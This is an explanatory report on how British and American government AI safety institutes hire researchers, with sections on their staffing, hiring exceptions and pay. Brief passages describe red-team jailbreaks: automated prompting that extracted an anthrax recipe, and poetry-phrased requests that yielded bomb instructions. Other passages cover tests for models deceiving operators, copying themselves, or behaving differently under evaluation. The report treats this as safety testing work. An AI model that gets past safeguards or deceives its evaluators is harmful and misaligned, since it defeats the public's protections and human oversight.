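# How Government AI Safety and Security Institutes Recruit Researchers from AI Companies

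## What government AI institutes do and why they hire from AI companies

A government AI safety or security institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom founded the first one in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same month. By May 2026, at least seven other countries (Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore) had something similar, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Most of the leading models come from a few companies, known as frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies also employ most of the people who know how to test such models well, so an institute that wants good testers has to look for many of them at the companies whose products it tests.

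### Testing, research and advice

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK institute's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set three tasks that still roughly describe the institute's work: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on making them safe, and passing the results to policymakers, companies and other governments.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The founding paper named four areas for early tests: whether a model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon, harms to society such as manipulation and bias, whether the model's safeguards hold up under attack, and abilities that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

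For the first area, the testers give the model a task of known difficulty and see how far it gets. One of the UK institute's cyber tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed it much faster. Because the attack is split into steps, the testers can also measure the progress of models that don't finish it.

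The institute also tests safeguards, which are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, most visibly its refusal to answer. Staff who play the attacker, known as a red team, try to get past them. When a reporter from The New York Times visited in May 2026, four members of the red team were trying to get a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax. It refused when they asked directly, but eventually produced a recipe after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The institute passes such findings to the company that made the model, which tries to repair the weakness and reports back.

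According to its founding paper, the institute would not declare any system "safe", would have no part in decisions to release a model, and was not a regulator.

The institutes' research goes beyond testing. The UK body, now called the AI Security Institute, lists work on alignment (getting models to behave as their makers intend) and control (overseeing models that may not). It also has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. Its staff wrote Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. Several other national institutes now use Inspect (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

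In Britain, the institute has had a very direct route for advising ministers. Jade Leung, who once led the governance team at OpenAI, was both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until she stepped back from both jobs at the end of September 2026. *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (Cabinet Office, 2026) gives personal circumstances as the reason. She remains vice-chair. Two months later, the institute's directors wrote publicly to the Prime Minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

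The US institute does similar core work with a different emphasis. It is housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists national-security risks first among the things to evaluate: cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The institute's other listed tasks include assessing adversary countries' AI systems, looking for backdoors in them, and guarding American technology against what the list calls burdensome foreign regulation. The UK institute has no published equivalent of that last task.

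### Why testing before release matters

Much of an institute's value depends on pre-release access, meaning permission to test a model before the company makes it public. At that stage the company can still strengthen a safeguard or hold the model back. If it later publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall them.

Testers who get only the finished product find that the model refuses many requests, and they learn little about its abilities from a refusal. A model that declines to write an attack program scores zero on a hacking test whether or not it could have written one. For this reason, developers frequently give the US institute versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that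 were still unreleased.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which it kept from the public because the model was so good at finding flaws in computer systems. The UK institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement.

### Names, hosts and present state

The UK institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The government first created the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the companies promised early access to their models. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. It became the AI Security Institute, or AISI, in February 2025, when ministers wanted it to focus more on crime and national security. It has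 been part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology throughout. Its director is Henry de Zoete, a tech investor and former adviser to the Prime Minister, and its chair is Ian Hogarth, also an investor.

The American institute has been renamed twice but still works on the same subject. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. In August 2024 NIST announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, for access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) but kept it within NIST (NIST 2025). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI.

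The US institute has no permanent head. The White House removed one director in April 2026, within days of his appointment. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In October the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, cites two former officials who described a looser arrangement in which staff report informally to a White House office. In that story, critics worry about political influence over test results, while others think being closer to the president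 could bring the institute more money.

The same story slightly overstates the change when it reports that the institute has stopped publishing its research. NIST has since listed new material from the institute, including a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do a task, which is open for comment until February 2027, and a notice about GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. Published assessments of American models are much harder to find.

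### Money and staff

The UK institute has £66 million per financial year, over 100 technical staff, and policy and operations teams on top. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. (The New York Times counted "roughly 100 employees" in all in May 2026. Either the institute has grown since, or the paper had only the technical people in mind.)

The American budget figures depend on what is counted. Congress allocated $10 million for 2026. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, June 2026), from NIST's budget officials, puts the figure at $11.0 million and the request for the following year at $28.0 million. A mid-2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, adds a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, for a total of about $15 million.

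This is why published comparisons disagree. At the exchange rate The New York Times used in May, £66 million is about $88 million, which is eight times the $11 million figure and a little under six times the $15 million one. Roughly in line with these ratios, ABC News puts the US budget at about one-eighth of the British one, and Transformer says the UK institute has almost six times the money. The £360 million that sometimes appears beside the American $10 million is the UK government's total backing, equal to between five and six years of the annual budget.

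Nobody seems to have published an official headcount for the US institute. Transformer reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff, which suggests that the US institute has around thirty people if the comparison is with the UK's technical staff, and somewhat more if it is with all UK staff. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated at the end of September 2026, lists six teams, none of which was hiring: agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships.

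### Why the skills sit in a few companies

When the UK government wrote its institute's founding paper in late 2023, few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, and most of that work happened inside the top companies, where outsiders could not verify the results. More organisations now do this work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a cluster of British firms and research groups that has formed around the institute, including the evaluation company Apollo Research. But three of the skills an institute needs still come mostly from frontier labs, some more than others.

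The case for hiring from AI companies is strongest for large-scale training. Building a frontier model means running one computation across many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Very few organisations can afford that, so very few people have done it. Institutes do not build such models, but they need people who understand how training shapes behaviour, both to study the safeguards developers add during training and to judge what the next model is likely to be able to do. Companies do not share this knowledge freely. The New York Times reports that the UK institute's researchers get no information about how the top models are made, whereas the institute claims privileged access to companies' "development approaches". Both could be true if the companies explain their safety methods but not the details of how they train their models. Someone who has worked on training at a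 lab already knows how it generally works, though confidentiality duties limit what they can pass on and the knowledge must become outdated quickly.

The second skill is elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. Suppose testers want to know whether a model can break into a network. If they describe the network in a chat window and ask, the model will probably fail. The same model may succeed if they let it run commands on a computer, keep notes during a long task and make a hundred attempts instead of one, and perhaps train it a little further on similar problems. A test result is therefore only a lower bound on ability, and a careless tester may report a dangerous model as harmless. The founding paper called the difference between measured and actual ability the evaluation-capability gap and made it a research topic. Lab staff get constant practice at closing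 this gap because getting the best performance out of new models is a large part of their job, and they have more computing power and earlier versions to practise on.

The third is attacking safeguards, where the companies' advantage is smallest. They can see how their own defences work and how real users try to beat them, but anyone with access to a chatbot can learn to attack one. Academics in Italy recently got bomb-making instructions out of a model by phrasing the request as poetry. Xander Davies, who leads the UK institute's red team, joined after studying at Harvard and turned down a technology job in San Francisco to do so.

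### Skills from outside the companies

Some of the knowledge an institute needs is scarce inside AI companies. If a model produces a recipe for a pathogen, a machine-learning engineer cannot tell whether it would work, but a specialist in biological weapons can. Much of what such specialists know is secret, so the founding paper argued that only governments can run evaluations touching national security. The US institute therefore employs biological and cybersecurity experts and measurement scientists alongside its AI engineers, and experts from other federal agencies help with some of its tests.

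The UK institute's recent leaders have similarly mixed backgrounds. Adam Beaumont, interim director until de Zoete took over, had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Of its two research directors, Pawan Mudigonda came from Google DeepMind, while Chris Summerfield runs a laboratory at the University of Oxford that studies how people process information. Summerfield's field is relevant to the institute's work on how AI can change people's minds, which includes a 2025 study finding that chatbots can shift political opinions.

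### Access by agreement

Neither the UK nor the US institute can order a company to hand over a model. Both work through voluntary agreements, unlike the European Union's AI Office, which enforces a law. These agreements can be fragile. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that in September 2026 the White House asked the frontier labs to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and access took 17 days to resume.

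Companies can stop cooperating, so an institute needs staff whose work makes cooperation worthwhile. A company gains little from outside testers who find only what its own red team has already found. Transformer notes that the safety documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and its sister model Fable, list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute discovered and none from the US one. The difference may come from staff numbers, or the US institute may report findings privately. Transformer describes the small American team as having some of the strongest technical people in Washington, and does not attribute the difference to a lack of talent.

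## Where the UK institute's researchers came from

When Ian Hogarth became chair of the Taskforce in June 2023, its parent department had about 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience in the field and had paused a PhD that April to advise the Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan. The institute now has more than 100 technical staff. Its early growth is fairly well documented because Hogarth wrote progress reports, but its later growth is much harder to follow.

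### From one researcher to more than a hundred

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report on 7 September, after 11 weeks of work. In it, Hogarth wrote that the research team had over 50 years of collective experience "at the frontier of AI". In its second report, seven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put the total at 150 years and claimed to have tripled its research team's capacity. Neither report contains a headcount.

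Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), published in February, reports 23 technical researchers with a combined 168 years of experience. Hogarth wanted 50 to 60 researchers by the end of that year. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published in May, describes a team of over 30 and plans for an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit there, but does not give the team's combined experience.

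| Date | Technical researchers | Combined years of frontier AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | no figure | over 50 |
| October 2023 | no figure | 150 |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | over 30 | no figure |
| November 2026 | over 100 | no figure |

(The AI Security Institute's blog index muddies the February row by describing the 23 as new researchers since October. In that case 23 newcomers would have added 18 years between them, less than a year each, unless several experienced people had left in the meantime. A total of 23 fits much better.)

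Based on the headcounts, roughly two-thirds of the institute's current technical staff joined after May 2024, or more if some of the early group have left. But almost everything the institute has published about where individual researchers came from is about people who joined before then, plus a few leaders.

### What the experience total measures

Hogarth first mentioned the researchers' total years of experience almost as an aside, writing in September 2023 that if years of experience were the metric for state capacity, the Taskforce had raised it by an order of magnitude. By October he was describing the total as something the Taskforce had promised to hold itself accountable for. In February 2024 he called it "our core KPI", but three months later it was no longer reported.

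Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had said in May 2023 that nobody in government could get AI right, and Hogarth quoted the remark to disagree with it. Counting combined years of experience made some sense as a response, because a plain headcount would have treated a new graduate and the head of a research group as equals. The rise from 3 years to 150 in 18 weeks is a real change by any measure.

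But none of the reports defines frontier AI experience, and the definition seems broad. In February 2024, 23 researchers had a combined 168 years of it, an average of about 7.3 years each. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that showed what very large language models could do, came out in 2020, so hardly anyone could have had seven years of experience with such systems. The total must include ordinary machine-learning research, and it probably includes doctoral study, since Rajkumar was credited with three years without having finished a PhD. If the average was similar in 2023, the Taskforce had about seven researchers in September and about twenty by the end of October.

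Geoffrey Irving joined the institute in 2024 after leading a safety team at Google DeepMind. Hogarth's February report credits him with 8 years in machine learning, while Irving's essay *Why I joined AISI*, published that October, gives 10 years.

A bigger problem for judging the institute's links with AI companies is that the total years of experience can triple without any change in the number of lab alumni. Suppose the September team had ten people with five years each, which makes 50, and four of them had come from frontier labs. The Taskforce then hires ten academics with ten years each. The total rises to 150, as Hogarth reported, but the team still has four lab alumni. Their share of the team falls from 40% to 20%, and their share of the total experience falls from 40% to about 13%. These numbers are invented, but they are compatible with the published ones.

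The total years of experience can also understate recruitment. If a professor with 15 years of experience returns to a university and five engineers with three years each arrive from OpenAI, the total stays the same. Something similar may help explain why it rose by only 18 years between November 2023 and January 2024. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who had helped to plan the first research programme, returned to academia and advocacy around then. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research director in October, did not take up the post. If the October total included both of them, the institute had to replace their years of experience before the total could grow.

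Some of the growth may also have come from existing staff gaining experience on the job. Twenty-three people who stay for three months gain almost six years between them, which would be a third of the reported rise if the institute updated its count for time served. The total also makes no allowance for part-time work. Yarin Gal, the Taskforce's first research director, remained an associate professor at Oxford, so if the Taskforce counted him, it included all his years of experience even though he worked there only part of the week.

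### The recruits with names

Three people are known to have gone from frontier labs into senior jobs at the institute. The first was Jade Leung, who joined in October 2023 from OpenAI, where she had led work on the governance of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work), including regulation and safety protocols for the company's future models. She became the institute's chief technology officer later, by May 2024, although TIME's profile of her says she left OpenAI to take that job.

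Hogarth seems to have been proudest of recruiting Geoffrey Irving. In the February 2024 report, he recalls that when he and Rajkumar were hiring the previous July, a candidate told them they might get some good people but perhaps never someone like Irving. Irving had co-led a Google Brain team that worked on proving theorems with neural networks, then led OpenAI's Reflection Team, which worked on language-model alignment, and then DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team. He started at the institute in April 2024.

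Pawan Mudigonda, the research director who came from Google DeepMind, was on the team there that built AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve algorithms. AlphaEvolve is a project to make AI more capable, so his lab experience differs somewhat from that of Leung and Irving, who had both worked on governance or safety at their companies.

The early team was more mixed than these three careers suggest. By September 2023, according to the first progress report, it included people with experience at the companies Microsoft and DeepMind, the nonprofits Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Hogarth did not name these researchers or say how many came from each place.

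Gal and Krueger came from universities in 2023, as did Chris Summerfield, the Oxford neuroscientist, in early 2024. Xander Davies, the red-team leader, who joined after Harvard, also belongs in this group. But academic and industry backgrounds overlap. Summerfield had been collaborating with DeepMind since it was a small start-up, so he counts as someone who has worked with a frontier lab, though not as someone who left one to join the institute. Leung wrote a doctoral thesis on AI governance at Oxford before working at OpenAI. A statement that staff have experience from industry and academia can therefore refer to some of the same people twice.

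Most of the named recruits from nonprofits joined temporarily. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, who founded the Collective Intelligence Project, came on secondment to work on tests of AI's social effects. Chowdhury ran Humane Intelligence, which had helped organise a very large public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference. She had earlier led a machine-learning ethics team at Twitter.

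Nonprofits probably matter more as a training route for junior staff. GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance, says in its annual report for 2025 that alumni of its programmes went to the UK institute that year, among other places. In its 2026 job advert *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, the AI Security Institute counts training through MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers, in a candidate's favour.

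Staff from intelligence agencies are the hardest to identify. The New York Times lists the agencies first among the places the institute's employees come from, ahead of academia and technology companies, but the only prominent name is Adam Beaumont, the former GCHQ officer who served as interim director. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, Beaumont has been in government since 2007 and, like many people who have worked in intelligence, has little online presence. Machine-learning researchers are easier to trace through their papers and former employers, so any list built from public names will overstate the share of staff from labs and universities and understate the share from the agencies.

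### Lab experience from partners

Some of the institute's early knowledge of frontier labs came from people who never joined its staff. In September 2023 the Taskforce began working with Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, on risks involving both AI and hacking. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the firm's work, had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a code-writing model, at OpenAI. Another early partner was ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release to see whether they could copy themselves and acquire resources.

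Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, sat on the Taskforce's advisory board alongside the director of GCHQ and the Deputy National Security Adviser. The network of partner organisations grew to 11 by the end of October 2023 and over 20 by February 2024.

This makes it harder to say who was on the team. In October 2023 Hogarth wrote that "our research team and partners" had published hundreds of papers at top conferences. One of the three recent examples he linked to, a paper on writing rules for an AI system with public input, came from the Collective Intelligence Project. He attributed the 150 years to the research team alone, but the Project's founders were both partners and secondees, so he could reasonably have included them in either count.

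### What share came from AI companies

The institute's four early progress reports don't give the proportion of staff who came from AI companies. Neither do Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*, from November 2024, or Beaumont's *Our 2025 year in review*, which describes the staff only as "experts with direct experience of the frontiers of AI" from around the world. The institute's current pages give a headcount of over 100, followed by examples.

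The AI Security Institute describes its researchers' backgrounds differently on different pages. Its blog page refers to "senior alumni from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford", while its about page refers to "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs". The 2026 job advert adds Anthropic to OpenAI and DeepMind, although nobody on the institute's list of leaders has worked there. (Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic, and sold his stake after joining the government to avoid a conflict of interest.) These descriptions don't show how many of the hundred researchers came from frontier labs, and would be accurate whether the number was five or sixty.

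Press coverage tends to emphasise the institute's hires from AI companies. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that the institute "poached big-name researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind", a description that Leung and Irving alone would justify. A photo caption in The New York Times describes the institute as "staffed by alumni from OpenAI and Google", but the article itself describes a broader mixture of spies, academics and technology workers.

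The job advert is better evidence about ordinary hiring, at least for the team that placed it, which studies whether AI systems behave differently when they are being tested. Research scientists need hands-on experience with language models, the ability to write experimental code and good judgement about which problems are worth pursuing, all of which people can acquire at a university or a nonprofit. The criterion closest to frontier-lab work, experience with very large models at scale, is on a list for engineers that the institute does not expect anyone to meet in full. The advert is open to people at various levels of experience and does not require employment at an AI company.

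It is plausible that lab alumni are more common near the top of the institute than in the rest of the technical staff. This is a guess, because the named people are disproportionately senior and an institute trying to recruit has good reason to mention its staff's most famous former employers first. The institute could settle the question by publishing a table of each person's last employer before joining, grouped so that no one can be identified.

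### The leadership in 2024 and in late 2026

None of the institute's three directors has come from a frontier lab. The first, Oliver Ilott, was a civil servant who had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. Hogarth hired him for his ability to build teams, and other people set the technical direction. In May 2024 the research leaders were Irving, Summerfield and Gal, as research directors, and Leung, as chief technology officer. Two of the four were lab alumni and two were Oxford academics.

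This arrangement loosened during 2025. In August Leung also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser and could no longer work full-time at the institute. Ilott was promoted to interim director general for AI in the department, and Beaumont replaced him in the autumn. Transformer read Beaumont's appointment as a sign that the institute's focus on national security would last. Ilott now runs the AI Taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). This is a different body from the 2023 Taskforce.

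Henry de Zoete took over as director in August 2026, and Beaumont returned to GCHQ. As a government adviser, de Zoete had played a key role in setting up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. He had also founded Look After My Bills, a start-up that went through the Silicon Valley programme Y Combinator in 2018. Nate Burnikell, a career civil servant who has been at the institute since it began, became chief strategy officer at the same time. As deputy director he had led its research teams, though he did not come from a research career.

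The institute's technical leaders are still split evenly between lab alumni and academics, but their number fell from four in 2024 to two by November 2026. The research directors are now Mudigonda, a lab alumnus, and Summerfield, an academic. Irving and Gal are no longer on the institute's list of leaders, which has no chief technology officer. Leung is listed as vice-chair, and she also advises the new AI Taskforce and holds a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

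## Hiring outside the normal civil service rules

Researchers who join the UK institute become civil servants. By default, Section 10 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to select civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. The department advertises the post, states its criteria, assesses every candidate against them and appoints in order of merit. An independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission, writes the detailed rules and audits how departments apply them. Judging candidates on a criterion that was missing from the advert counts as a breach. One of the regulator's commissioners chairs most external competitions for directors.

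The institute went to the Commission in 2024 because normal civil service hiring was too slow for the people it wanted. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), these researchers are among the most heavily recruited people in their fields and normally go from application to onboarding in one week, which is less time than a two-week job advert would stay open. The Commission gives no source for the one-week figure, which presumably came from the institute and may describe AI companies at their fastest. Even if a month is more typical, someone who already has a company's offer has little reason to wait for a government panel, and security clearance can add further delay.

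### The UK exception, step by step

Section 12 of the same Act lets the Commission exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The institute's parent department argued in its business case that the institute had to be set up and run quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that its roles needed AI skills the department could not find elsewhere in government.

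The Commission sorts exceptions into ten categories. The institute has made its senior-paid hires under Exception 1, for temporary appointments, rather than Exception 4, for highly specialist skills. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024), temporary appointments are justified by urgent or short-term work, so appointees don't need rare skills. The legal case for these hires therefore seems to depend more on the need for speed than on the shortage of AI researchers.

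A department can usually approve an exception itself, for up to two years, if the grade and salary are both below the minimum for Senior Civil Service Pay Band 2, which is roughly director level. Otherwise the Commission has to agree first. The institute pays some technical staff a lot by civil service standards, so a research engineer who manages nobody can need the Commission's approval because of salary alone.

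Class approvals remove most of that wait. Under a class approval, the Commission allows a department a set number of exceptions before the department has chosen whom to appoint. The Commission began piloting this with the institute in 2024, at first for a small number of hires. Its conditions, which it calls guardrails, limited the types of role and required several technical and behavioural interviews. The institute could appoint people within these conditions without making a new case to the Commission each time, but it had to report its appointments regularly.

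The Commission was satisfied with the results and raised the department's allowance. It has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations. In 2024–25 it issued ten class approvals, including one that let Australian personnel work in Britain's nuclear submarine programme, according to its annual report (Civil Service Commission, 2025).

### How many people came in this way

The Civil Service Commission publishes the names of people hired under class approvals at director-level pay or above only twice a year, in a separate list. *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) has 33 names for April to September 2025, 15 of them at the institute. Those 15 are all temporary appointments of 24 months and include the heads of testing and alignment, several engineers and a chief information security officer. The other 18 are all secondments, in which a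 person works for one body while still employed by another. The institute's true number may be higher, because the list omits people whose names the Commission withheld for confidentiality.

The Civil Service Commission's better-known monthly list, *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026), has 12 names for January 2026, none of them from the institute. The list covers only cases the Commission approved individually, so anyone who relied on it alone could easily underestimate how often the institute uses exceptions.

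Neither list includes less well-paid staff, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request covers some of them. It lists 15 people the department hired by exception between 4 July and 19 August 2024 (its covering text gives 14). Five were technical staff at the institute, four of them at the middle grade of Senior Executive Officer and one a grade or two higher. Replying to a similar request two weeks earlier, the department called its recent number of exceptions typical and gave the institute's short-term technical appointments as one reason for it.

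Five hires in under seven weeks is a rate of nearly 40 a year, and the institute had just over 30 technical researchers that May. Seven weeks is too short a period to give more than a rough estimate, but the rate suggests that exceptions were a main way into the institute in 2024, and perhaps the main one. Across the whole civil service, about 7% of people appointed in 2024–25 came in by exception.

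The regulator, the Civil Service Commission, refused only eight of the 461 requests it considered that year. It approved 421 as submitted and 32 in part. Departments may be bringing it sound cases, or it may be lenient, and the totals are consistent with either explanation.

### Routes into the US institute

The US institute didn't need a special arrangement with a regulator because faster ways to hire already existed. In an ordinary federal competition, the agency scores and ranks applicants and gives preference to military veterans. Direct-hire authority lets it skip these steps. Personnel staff send the hiring manager every applicant who meets the minimum requirements, and the manager may choose any of them.

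In 2019, NIST announced this kind of authority for some of its upper-level technical posts (ExecutiveGov, 2019). At the end of December 2023, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, added a government-wide version for AI jobs that lasts through 2028 (Government Executive, *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities for AI*, 2024). OPM also allowed temporary Schedule A appointments of up to two years for people who support AI work in nontechnical roles.

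NIST used direct hire for technical posts at the institute under President Biden and kept using it under President Trump, for example for its agent security and frontier assessment teams. It can extend these appointments up to four years without another competition.

The full length of the hiring process is hard to establish because the published record covers only the time a vacancy stays open. One analyst job at the institute was open for a week, according to NIST's *Management and Program Analyst (AI) Job in Washington, DC* (2024). A vacancy for an AI research scientist was open from 4 to 29 December 2025, but NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, which announced it on the agency's own website, appeared only on 19 December, ten days before the deadline. Both vacancies were open for at least a week, which is how long candidates expect the whole hiring process to take, according to the British regulator.

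The standard application process also suits AI researchers poorly. NIST classifies them as IT specialists, so candidates must show IT-related experience in four general competencies, including customer service. Under the more recent job notices, reviewers read only the first two pages of a résumé, which is awkward for researchers with many papers.

The recent notices also make the job less secure. New staff may have to serve a one-year trial period, and their employment then ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest. The Biden-era notice mentioned a possible trial period but not this condition. New staff were already at risk of dismissal in early 2025. On the first day of Trump's second term, OPM suggested that agencies consider firing staff who were still on probation, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety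 Institute* (2025). The institute had been hiring for about a year, so many of its staff would have been on probation.

Other people came on loan. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford University, became a senior adviser in 2024 while on public service leave, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced. A university programme helped make the leave possible, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor*. In April 2024, Conrad Stosz came from the White House budget office on a temporary assignment, and he later became the institute's full-time head of policy, CDO Magazine reported. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, also lets agencies borrow staff from outside the federal government. *Governing by Assignment*, a study of that law, discusses the conflicts of interest that such loans can create and proposes that department heads approve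 some of the loans that put outsiders in leadership posts.

Institutes seem to have used contractors more for computing than for researchers. MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* describes a notice in which NIST looked for companies to host open-weight models, which anyone can download, so that the institute could evaluate them.

### The 2026 call for AI experts

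NIST released the institute's call for AI experts in December 2025. Smith (2026) covered it the following March in *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offered three ways to take part: federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits. It sought software engineers, AI researchers, specialists in cybersecurity and biology, and people who knew how to measure AI systems in real settings. They would help with 17 tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had given the institute.

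The call listed no salaries or start dates, which gave someone with an offer from a frontier lab little information for comparing the two. Filling in its form did not count as applying for a job, and people still had to apply through the federal jobs website. Guest researchers may not become government employees. NIST says that associate researchers at another of its units work beside federal staff on one-year renewable terms without being federal employees.

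Recruitment was evidently still a problem later that month, when NIST (2026) asked its outside advisers how to hire talented AI researchers faster. According to NIST, no team at the institute was hiring in September, but the applied systems team was still taking part in a research fellowship scheme run through the National Academies, with rounds in February and August.

### Whom fast hiring favours

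Open competition protects candidates unknown to the hiring team, which could otherwise go straight to people it already knows. The risk is greater in a field this small, where recruiters and candidates often share a former employer, university or training programme. In an earlier scheme to prepare for Brexit, the Commission let departments hire temporary staff in bulk for up to three years, on salaries as high as £142,500, without its specific approval. The FDA, a union for senior civil servants, objected on similar grounds, complaining in *Suspending open and fair competition for Brexit is a worrying development* that the scheme relaxed long-standing rules. The Commission calls class approvals novel, but they look rather like a more tightly controlled version of that scheme.

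The Commission's 2024 review partly supports the worry, though it did not single out the institute. The Commission examined 550 exceptions that departments had made on their own authority in July and August 2024, after public interest in several appointments that followed the general election. The five institute hires that the department disclosed date from the same weeks. The Commission was largely satisfied and found only two breaches, both over record-keeping at the Foreign Office. But some departments could not properly explain why they had chosen a particular person or why they needed an exception for the full two years. The Commission recommended that every request explain how the department had identified the person. Its *Appointments by Exception Delegated to Departments* (2026) found that by March 2026, 52% of organisations had fully adopted the recommendations and 48% had partly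 adopted them.

Kate Owen, chief executive of the Civil Service Commission, says the arrangement with the institute works by applying the existing rules with judgement, "not by lowering standards". The safeguards are the interviews, the limit on numbers, the regular reports and the publication of senior names. At the end of the term, a department that wants to make a temporary appointee permanent without a new open competition must also use a process that the Commission has approved as fair and based on merit.

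Several rounds of interviews are good evidence that the hires are capable, but they don't show who else might have applied if they had heard about the job. The published lists give each person's name, job title and length of appointment, but not their last employer or how the institute found them, so an outsider can't tell how many of the 15 already knew someone on the team. All 15 were appointed for the maximum of 24 months. The review criticised other departments for using the maximum without a clear reason, though here the Commission had agreed to the terms in advance.

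The AI Security Institute also advertises jobs publicly. In October 2026 it had eight openings on a public job board, and at least four were expressions of interest, which let people put themselves forward before there is a specific post to fill. People with no connections at the institute can be hired this way, but it is unknown how many are.

In the United States, NIST posts its direct-hire vacancies publicly, but managers can choose any qualified applicant without following a ranking. Military veterans are most clearly disadvantaged, because direct hire removes the preference they would have in an ordinary federal competition.

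## Pay compared with AI companies, and why some researchers accept less

The UK institute pays most of its technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. That is generous for the civil service but would be a large pay cut for many people at a frontier lab. The average civil servant in London earned about £39,000 when the institute placed its first adverts in November 2023, according to The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*.

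### The UK pay bands

Each salary combines ordinary civil service base pay, which has to fit centrally controlled bands, with a technical allowance, which narrows the gap with industry. The AI Security Institute tells applicants that the allowance is part of their normal pay and that they can spend it however they like. The current figures below come from the institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed on 30 September 2026. The last column comes from its older *Cyber Security researcher* advert.

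| Level | Total salary | Base | Technical allowance | Base in the older advert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £35,720 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £42,495 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £55,805 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £68,770 |
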